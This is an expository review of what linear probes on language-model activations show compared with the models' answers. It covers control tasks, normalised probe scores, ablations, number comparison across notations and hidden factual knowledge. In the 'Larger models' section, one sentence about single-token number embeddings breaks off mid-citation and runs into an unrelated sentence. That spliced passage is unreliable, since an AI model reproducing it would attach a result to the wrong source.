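# When linear probes and behavior disagree about what a language model knows

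## What a probe measures and what a behavioral test measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether they can read a property of the input from it, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. A behavioral test scores only the network's answers. Both provide evidence about what a language model knows, but they often disagree. Some models fail tasks that require a property a probe can detect accurately, while others do a task well even though a linear probe finds little. This matters in practice because researchers also want to use probes to catch deception or dangerous knowledge that a model's answers don't show.

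*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the first probing studies to 2015 and notes that later ones took a good probe score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of what a network had learned, often without defining these words. Much of the confusion about what a probe measures comes from these undefined terms.

### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes in live systems, describes it as the standard place to probe. The values of these vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the model's activations, or hidden states.

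To build a probe, researchers run labeled inputs through the model and save the activation vector h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. They leave the model itself frozen. Then they fit

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the property holds. Training adjusts w and b to fit these probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. Researchers test the probe on examples left out of training. They should choose the layer using a third set of examples, because picking the best of thirty layers on the test data would make the probe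 look more accurate than it is.

For a yes-or-no property, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe gets right. Accuracy means little without a comparison. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear probe to tag names, such as those of people and places. The probe reached 93.5% accuracy, but giving every word the most common label already reached 86.1%. For a numerical property, a linear regression replaces the classifier, and R² replaces accuracy. R² is the share of the property's variance that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

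AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the threshold later chosen to separate yes from no. A detector with a perfect AUROC can still respond to things it isn't meant to detect, as an example in Klein's (2026) *Decodability Is Not Validity* shows. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it doesn't, and let N do the same for the food. Both T and the mixed score T + 0.5N detect praise of the service with an AUROC of 1, since reviews that praise it get 1 or 1.5 on the mixed score and the others get 0 or 0.5. However, rewriting the sentence about the food to reverse its opinion changes the mixed score but not T. Klein found the same effect in probes trained on reviews in which the two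 opinions mostly agreed. For the most accurate probes on one model, rewriting only the food sentence moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the distance between the two classes.

Behavioral tests are less uniform than probes. The experimenter puts a question in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples or room to reason first, and a parser turns the reply into a score. Behavioral competence therefore means succeeding reliably when the question is asked in a specified way, and a failure may come from the wording or the answer format as easily as from a lack of knowledge. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked several models for just two whole numbers, a wager and a risk rating, but only 49,351 of the 54,450 replies contained a valid rating.

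### How high is a high score?

A probe that tags parts of speech with 97% accuracy may be reading the grammatical category from the activations, or it may only be identifying each word and applying the usual tag it has memorized for that word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to tell the difference. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The language model could not have learned the random tags, so the probe can predict them only by memorizing.

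On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's extra tenth of a point on the real tags may reflect only a greater capacity to memorize, which is the main reason for preferring linear probes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds the related reason that a flexible classifier can succeed using boundaries that match no direction in the model.

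*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random labeling in control tasks makes them too unlike the real task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, so pure memorization is the best possible way to solve it. Belinkov pointed out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that nobody had shown how to extend them to sentences. Later work has adapted the method. For instance, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) attaches random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning to test how well a probe could do just by detecting how far along the chain each position is.

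A control task detects memorization by the probe, but it doesn't measure how much of a high score comes from information that is easy to read from the input before the model has computed anything of interest. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would set off an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 0.83 to 0.87. The same probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses. Guessing would score 0.5, so most of the larger model's gain over guessing was available from any competent reading of the prompt.

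Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a formula. The floor is the R² that one can reach from a declared set of simple inputs, without the computation that the probe is meant to reveal. The ceiling is the R² that the full input allows; activations computed from the input cannot carry more than the input does. The normalized score is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

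the share of the available room that the probe recovers. Take an R² of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9. If the floor is 0.1, U is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If the floor is 0.5, U is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and with a floor of 0.6 the probe has shown nothing. Garg's real cases vary as much. Probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, had a raw R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, which looks like a clear difference. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probes recovered 57% and 52% of the room, nearly the same share.

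U is reliable only if the floor is well chosen. An investigator who leaves an easy cue out of the "simple inputs" will wrongly credit the model with it, so Garg recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the probe scores. Nobody can compute the true ceiling for text, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower U. Some published claims about language models held up under this measure. For others, including those based on certain probes of Othello boards and of true statements, most of the probe's score came from the text itself.

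### Present, decodable, used, performed

A probe that clears its floor still supports only a modest conclusion. Four claims about a property are easy to run together:

- The information is present: some rule, however complicated, recovers the property from the activations.
- The information is linearly decodable: a linear probe predicts the property on new examples, well above the floor.
- The model uses the information: changing it inside the model changes the output.
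- The model performs the task: its answers are reliably right where the task requires the property.

Each can hold while the next one fails.

If the activations preserve the input without loss, they contain everything computable from the input, as Hewitt and Liang observed. That information need not lie along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small model to divide whole numbers modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. In runs where the model found an irregular solution, it reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

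A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't use the information, because the nonlinear layers above the probe may still extract it. The opposite assumption is common. Elazar and colleagues held that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information, and *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability necessary for a causal role. The result above does not strictly refute this assumption, since the probe's 20% was well above the 1% or so expected from guessing, but it does show how little a low score proves. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the model chose competently between two actions, but a probe for the continuation it had not chosen failed to beat simple baselines. The paper traces part of the failure to the design of the probe's task and rightly declines to infer that the model has no such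 representation.

Researchers have focused most on whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes decoded the property about equally well from both.

Elazar and colleagues looked for use directly, in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Their procedure starts with a linear probe for some property. They delete the direction it relies on from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, delete that direction as well, and continue until no linear probe beats the commonest label. Then they let the model finish its computation and count the words it still predicts correctly. Because any damage to the activations might hurt, they also delete an equal number of random directions for comparison.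 These are their results for words that the model could see in its input, in percent:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, nothing removed | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
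| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech matters a great deal to the model's predictions. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them doesn't harm the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, since the procedure had to delete 738 directions and deleting that many at random was almost as destructive. Probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties studied, though six is a small sample. The null results also don't rule out that the model uses a property earlier, because the deletions took place just before the word-prediction stage. The paper suggests that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

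Besides deletion, interventions include steering and patching. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations during a run, replacing h with h + αv, to see whether the output shifts. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output changes to match the copied content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes removing a component, which tests whether the behavior needs it, from replacing everything else, which tests whether that component is sufficient.

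Steering had almost no effect in a study by Walsh and Barkett. People take different risks after a realized loss than after one that exists only on paper, and the study tested whether language models do too. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, Walsh and Barkett computed the average difference between activations for realized and paper outcomes over 756 pairs of prompts. The resulting direction separated new prompts of the two kinds, but adding it at five strengths, four positive and one negative, did not change the median wager or the median risk rating. When asked directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper, the model was right 52% of the time. Steering shifted those answers slightly in the expected direction, so the representation may have some effect on the model's output. A null result for one direction at one layer also cannot rule out that the model uses the representation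 by another route.

A probe's direction can combine features that differ in how much they influence the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Only about one in eight of the features the probe weighted most also ranked high in influence on the model's true-or-false answer. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the experiment on five resamples of the data, removing the shared features still flipped more answers than removing the probe-only features, but the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%).

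A model can also use a property and still give wrong answers. Elazar and colleagues repeated their deletions on words hidden from BERT, the harder task it was trained for. Its accuracy was 57.0%, and it dropped to 33.3% when they deleted part of speech, compared with 54.6% when they deleted random directions. So BERT was using part of speech. But knowing that a hidden word is a noun isn't enough to identify it, and BERT still got 43% of the hidden words wrong before anything was deleted.

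### Crossing the probe with the answer

A probe and a behavioral test can each succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) counted how often each combination occurred in classifying user requests, a problem that arises when models use external tools. They sorted requests by three yes-or-no questions: does the request need outside information, does it need calculation or other processing, and does it change anything in the world, as a booking does? Using 1,600 labeled requests, they trained one probe per question on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For the behavioral test, they gave the same model the definitions and four worked examples and had it state the three labels. They tested the probes and the model on the same 920 new requests, and success meant getting all three labels right.

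For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right on 94.0% of requests and the model's stated answers on 68.0%. The paper reports how often only the probe was right and how often only the stated answer was right. How often both were right and how often both were wrong can be found by subtraction.

| | Stated answer right | Stated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 64.5% (both succeed) | 29.6% (decodable without competence) |
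| Probe wrong | 3.6% (competence without decodability) | 2.4% (both fail) |

The asymmetry that Choo and colleagues stress, between 29.6% and 3.6%, adds almost nothing to the 26-point gap in accuracy between the probe and the model. If the probe's mistakes were independent of the model's, accuracies of 94.0% and 68.0% alone would produce cells of about 30% and 4%. The argument therefore depends on whether the two accuracies can be fairly compared.

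The comparison is like for like in two respects. The probe and the model were tested on the same items, and both were scored by the share of requests with all three labels right. Many comparisons use mismatched measures, such as AUROC for the probe and accuracy for the model, although AUROC needs no threshold and a model's answer has one built in. A stricter approach is to test the probe only on the items the model gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) did this for a task with about fifty candidate answers, and the probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the model's errors.

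Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The best of them, which counts short sequences of words and letters and uses no language model, scored 86.0%. The probes scored 94.0%, which closes 57% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, so they do pick up something the text classifier misses. On 220 further requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 60.5% and the best text classifier 38.6%. But the classifier that counts words and letters also beat the model's own stated answers, by 18 points, and that lead reflects its training on 1,600 labeled examples rather than any unstated knowledge.

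A probe learns the labeling scheme from many examples, while the model gets only a prompt, a difference called the supervision gap. The scheme has conventions that are easy to miss, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. The prompt's four worked examples also cannot cover all eight combinations of labels. The paper acknowledges the unequal access and does not claim that the model could never state the labels with another prompt or further training. A fair test has to close the gap or measure it, for instance by fine-tuning the model on the probe's labels. It should also try better prompts and better models. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), probes beat prompting at recognizing some analogies in open models, while two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, matched the probes through prompting alone.

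A fair test also needs an intervention, which Choo and colleagues did not attempt. Without one, the 29.6% cell has two possible explanations. The model may compute what a request requires but lose that information before it answers, in which case strengthening or patching the activations should correct the answer. Or the activations may carry the distinction only as a by-product of reading the sentence, and later layers don't use it, in which case the same intervention should have no effect.

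## Comparing numbers written in different notations

Many small language models can tell that 580 is larger than 570 but often answer incorrectly when asked "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports tests of such comparisons on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When one was in scientific notation, they were right only 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Linear probes on the same models' activations picked the larger number 94 to 99% of the time.

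The data were 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, with one number in each pair converted to scientific notation. Yuchi and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing. In the behavioral test, the prompt gave one worked example and then the question. The probes read activations from the question alone. The table also includes results from later fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs. All figures are percentages of correct comparisons.

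| Model | Answers, one example in the prompt | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with a probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
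| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

### Reading a number's size

Yuchi and colleagues trained two main kinds of probe. The magnitude probe takes the activation vector h at the last token of a number x and predicts the number's logarithm, w·h + b ≈ log₂ x. The method comes from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). An error of 0.033 in the logarithm is an error of about 2.3% in the number, whether the number is 50 or 50 million. The best probe on Mistral 7B had that median error and an R² above 0.998 on a mixture of both notations. On numbers taken from scientific papers, the R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%.

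The first of these scores would be very high even for a predictor given only the number of digits. The data contain equally many numbers of each length, so length alone accounts for most of the variation in log₂ x. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, such a predictor would reach an R² of about 0.988. The Mistral probe explains a little over four-fifths of the remaining variation, so it also picks up some information about the leading digits. Length is especially easy to read in scientific notation because the exponent indicates it, and the probe reads from the exponent token.

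The probe may rely on different cues in the two notations. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a magnitude probe on ordinary notation and tested it on scientific notation, its R² fell to 0.56, and in the other direction it fell to 0.34. Counting digits would achieve a far higher R² than either. A probe trained on a mixture of the two notations works well on both, but with thousands of weights it can do this by adding two unrelated cues, one for each notation.

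Yuchi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to probes that were trained on only one kind of data and overfitted to specific prompts. This is plausible. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts decoded numbers poorly in ordinary prose, while probes trained on prose worked in both settings. The narrowly trained probes had failed to detect a representation that both settings shared. So the low transfer scores don't prove that a model stores 570 and 5.7 × 10² in separate ways. But before saying that the model "knows" how big the number is, one would want evidence of a representation that stays the same when the notation changes. A high score within each notation, or on a mixture of the two, doesn't provide that evidence.

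### Reading which number is larger

The comparison probe is applied at the last token of the prompt, after both numbers, and estimates the probability that the first is larger. Yuchi and colleagues compared it with two other ways of ranking the numbers from the activations. The first predicts each magnitude separately and compares the predictions. It starts to fail when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two, and is no better than guessing when they differ by less than about 15%. The second trains a probe to predict the ratio directly, as log₂(a/b), and is somewhat more accurate. The comparison probe also loses accuracy near ties, but in four of the seven models it remains much more accurate than both alternatives. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these four models presumably carry out the comparison internally.

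For the other three models, the probe itself may be comparing the numbers. If the activations contain log₂ a along one direction and log₂ b along another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other. Its success would then show only that both numbers were still available at the end of the prompt.

A probe could also use a cruder shortcut and compare only the first digits. The two numbers in a pair appear to have the same number of digits, as 570 and 580 do, so their first digits usually show which is larger. Two random first digits differ eight times in nine, and guessing when they match brings the accuracy to 94.4%. This rule ignores the exponent and doesn't require knowing how big either number is. The probes on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 did about as well as the rule. Those on Llama 2 and Qwen3 scored over 98%, so they must have used later digits too.

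### Why the answers are worse

Each probe was trained on 8,000 labeled pairs, while each model was given only one example. Fine-tuning the models to answer correctly on the same 8,000 pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. The probes averaged 96.4%, so giving the models the same training data closed 34 of the 39 points between their answers and the probes. Llama 3.1 became more accurate than its own probe. The fine-tuning may have taught the models to state a ranking they had already computed, or it may have taught them to compare the numbers, perhaps by first digits.

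Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again with an extra term in the training loss, L = L_answer + 0.02 · L_probe, where L_probe is the error of a comparison probe attached nine-tenths of the way up the network. This pushes the model to make the ranking easier to decode while it learns to answer. The average rose to 94.8%. (The abstract describes the extra 3.2 points as a gain over the base models, but it is a gain over ordinary fine-tuning.)

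Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers, but their evidence is weak. Half of the average gain comes from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The probe loss also uses the same labels as the answers, so it may just be a more effective way to teach the task. Adding the magnitude probe's loss did not help, though it ought to have if the models represented magnitudes poorly. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the magnitudes were already accurate enough. They also acknowledge that they never changed the activations during a run to see whether the answer changed too, which a fair test would require.

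Some of the failures have little to do with numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, regardless of the values. A model that does this will score about 50% on a balanced test even if it knows every answer. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 switched to always naming the first. They think it was copying the position of the example's answer, but the details are uncertain because the paper describes that answer as coming second, while the prompt it prints has it first. Still, the example's order clearly had an effect, so the one-shot scores of these two models are almost no evidence of what they know.

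All the models improved when given up to five examples in which the correct answer alternated between first and second place, and Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 lost their bias. The small models still did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%, which copying the example can't explain.

Yuchi and colleagues' most developed explanation is that information formed in a late layer has few layers left in which to influence the answer. For scientific notation, the best magnitude probes sit near the top of the network, and accurate comparison probes appear in later layers than accurate magnitude probes. Across the seven models, the average quality of the probes in the first three layers correlates strongly with the accuracy of the answers, even though these early probes are poor. The comparison probe scores in the table correlate much less strongly with one-shot accuracy,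 at about 0.45, which means little with seven models.

Interventions on related tasks make the timing account more credible. Zhu and colleagues had Mistral 7B add four-digit numbers and patched activations at different layers. Patching a number's tokens had a large effect on the sum before layer 14 of 32 and almost none after layer 20, while patching the last token of the prompt showed the reverse. If the model compares numbers on a similar schedule, a magnitude that first becomes readable at the number's own tokens in the last layers would come too late to affect the answer.

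Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar split by steering models along a magnitude direction while they compared quantities. In early layers, this shifted the model's choice 4.1 times as much as steering in random directions. In later layers, where the distances between activations best matched the logarithms of the numbers, it shifted the choice only 1.2 times as much. A property may therefore have little influence on the answer in the layer where it is easiest to decode, though a linear intervention could also miss a nonlinear use of the same information.

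The correlation across models remains weak evidence because it rests on seven points, two of which come from models that ignored the numbers. A better-trained model would probably also have both better early layers and better answers, without one causing the other. Copying late-layer activations into an earlier layer of the same model would test the timing account more directly. If answers are wrong because the ranking arrives too late, supplying it sooner should correct some of them.

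### One magnitude or separate digits?

So far, "magnitude" has meant a single quantity that a linear probe can read. Zhu and colleagues argue that models encode numbers this way. They trained probes on Llama 2 and Mistral while the models added numbers of two to ten digits. The R² was high at every layer, and small neural networks did no better as probes than linear regression. Steering Mistral along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 made its answer larger in 73% of cases. However, the probes got within 1% of the true number less than half the time. Counting any larger answer as a success is also a loose standard. In one case, steering changed a sum of 6,455 to 12,515.

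Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a correct sum of 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, as if it had got one digit wrong and kept the others. If it stored a number as one slightly noisy quantity, its wrong answers should fall close to the right one.

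They found the same in comparisons. Levy and Geva asked the model to compare pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A noisy magnitude would make 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921. (These error rates also show that comparing numbers in the same notation is not flawless for every model and prompt, as it was for Yuchi and colleagues.)

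Levy and Geva looked for the digits directly by training probes that map each digit t to a point on a circle, (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so that 9 lies next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of a new number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers. Reading the whole number as one position on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

They then edited Llama 3's internal representation of digits. Given "375 + 0 =", moving the tens digit halfway around its circle should make the model answer 325. These edits produced the exact intended number in 10 to 15% of runs, and something close to it in about half. Edits along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number in under 1%. The results are stronger evidence that the model uses the digit code than that it uses the magnitude direction, although the low rate of exact success suggests that other representations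 contribute.

One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments supports the digit account. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at the digit 6 with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. A probe at that token reads the number so far, which would change from 56 to 99. But the model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so only the digit had changed. The number so far was decodable at that token, but the model did not use it in the sum. Mistral splits numbers into single-digit tokens, which may encourage a digit code, but Levy and Geva found the same code in Llama 3, which has a separate token for every number up to 999.

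Yuchi and colleagues found that models, including much larger ones, made more mistakes when the numbers were close. This could mean that the models compare single magnitudes, but a model that compares digit by digit would also make more mistakes on close numbers, because they usually share their first digit. A better test would use pairs for which the two explanations predict different results. For example, 5.98 × 10² and 602 differ by less than 1% but have different first digits, while 6.1 × 10² and 650 differ by more than 6% but share a first digit. A model that compares noisy magnitudes should make more mistakes on the first pair, and one that compares digit by digit should make more on the second.

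The two codes may also be parts of a single code. Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as combinations of sine waves. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, while a much longer one changes slowly, as size does. Probes built on this idea recovered the exact number with over 80% accuracy in nearly all the models and layers tested. But a wave pattern alone doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the digits. *Convergent Evolution* reports that an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer, but the classes of numbers that a probe must tell apart were about a hundred times less well separated in the LSTM.

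Probes can usually read a number's digits easily in large transformers. For example, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also found near-perfect probes for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models' answers also mix numerical value with similarity between digit strings. They asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. Numerical distance on a logarithmic scale explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, and the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other explained 21%. Together they explained 73%. This mixture can cause practical errors. A model asked whether 231 or 357 is closer to 331 may choose 231 because only one digit differs, even though 357 is closer in value.

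Comparing numbers across notations raises the question of which of these codes carries over. Levy and Geva partly answer this for digits. Their probes, trained only on numerals, also decoded number words from "zero" to "fifty" with 68.6% accuracy at the best layer. Scientific notation is different because the model has to combine the digits with an exponent.

### Larger models

Yuchi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first, and its smaller version. With one example in the prompt, the models scored 94.2% and 92.1%. On pairs of numbers less than about 7% apart, their accuracy was 75 to 85%. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe these models, so it is unknown whether their activations contain a more accurate ranking than their answers.

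*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and notation. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other two before its accuracy fell below 90%, and GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni gives no separate score for comparisons across notations.

Room to reason makes a large difference to numerical tasks in general. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*

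In a 2025 study, GPT-5's accuracy at exact multiplication was 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Ni found that extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy on unusually long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, using 21 times as many tokens, but lowered it on shorter ones from 92.5% to 86.4%.

Writing before answering should help a model compare numbers across notations. The model can convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and then compare two numbers in the same notation, which even the seven small models did without error. A current frontier model that reasons first should rarely get such a question wrong. Yuchi and colleagues found the large gap between probe and answer in small models that had to answer immediately, given a single example.

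## Facts a model encodes but does not state

A model must do a calculation to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580, and the result may come too late to affect its answer. Recalling who manufactured a bus takes much less calculation, yet models get such questions wrong even when a probe on their activations identifies the right answer.

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt began much of this work with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which trains a probe without labels for which statements are true. The method turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and the probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

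(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Neither term is specific to truth, so any other property that consistently differs between the two statements would also satisfy the formula.

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues trained linear probes on labeled answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes could tell true answers from false ones much more often than the model gave true answers itself. Steering the model also made its answers more truthful. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because a probe that labels answers true or false gets half of a balanced set right by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer is much less likely to guess correctly.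 Later studies made the comparison fairer by having the probe choose among several answers to one question.

### Picking one answer out of thirty

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, first looked for the token at which a probe best detects errors. If a model names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then calls it an iconic city, the most informative token is the last token of "Hartford". For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a linear probe at that token separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.75 for the best score based on the model's token probabilities.

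Researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon only once, but the probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct.

The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Mistral 7B Instruct answered correctly with each of four ways of choosing an answer. "Greedy" means taking the most likely token at each step, which is the usual way to get a single answer.

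| What the 30 samples looked like | Greedy | Random sample | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Right answer and a wrong one about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

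The jump from 0 to 53% overstates the probe's advantage, because that row contains only questions on which the most common answer was wrong. Any method that sometimes departs from the most common answer will gain on those questions and lose on the ones where that answer was right, as the probe does in the second row. Over all questions, the probe beats the most common answer by four points, but in the base version of Mistral, before instruction training, it does three points worse. The gains were often larger on arithmetic word problems.

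A random sample is a better comparison for the third row, and 53% is far above its 15%. But part of that difference could come from ignoring how often each answer occurred. Choosing at random between the two towns would pick Blaenavon half the time, while a random sample would pick it one time in thirty. Orgad and colleagues didn't include a baseline that chooses at random among the distinct answers.

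One suggested explanation is that training a model to predict likely text may favor a common answer over a true one. The probe also had supervision that the model lacked, because it was trained on other, labeled TriviaQA answers.

### Ranking answers the model never gives

A probe that recognizes a wrong answer need not contain any information about the right one. It may only detect that the model is unsure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dealt with this by defining knowledge as a ranking. Take a question q, a set A of correct answers (including different wordings) and a set B of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the answer according to S is then

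K(q; S) = (number of pairs with a in A, b in B and S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| · |B|),

the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This resembles AUROC, but K compares only answers to the same question. A probe therefore gains nothing by detecting that some questions are easier for the model than others. Knowledge of a fact is perfect when K = 1. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one wording to save computation.

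External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods can also use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, and "Volvo" is also an acceptable answer, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the probe's score and two external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, and P(True), the probability that it labels the answer correct when shown it.

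| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

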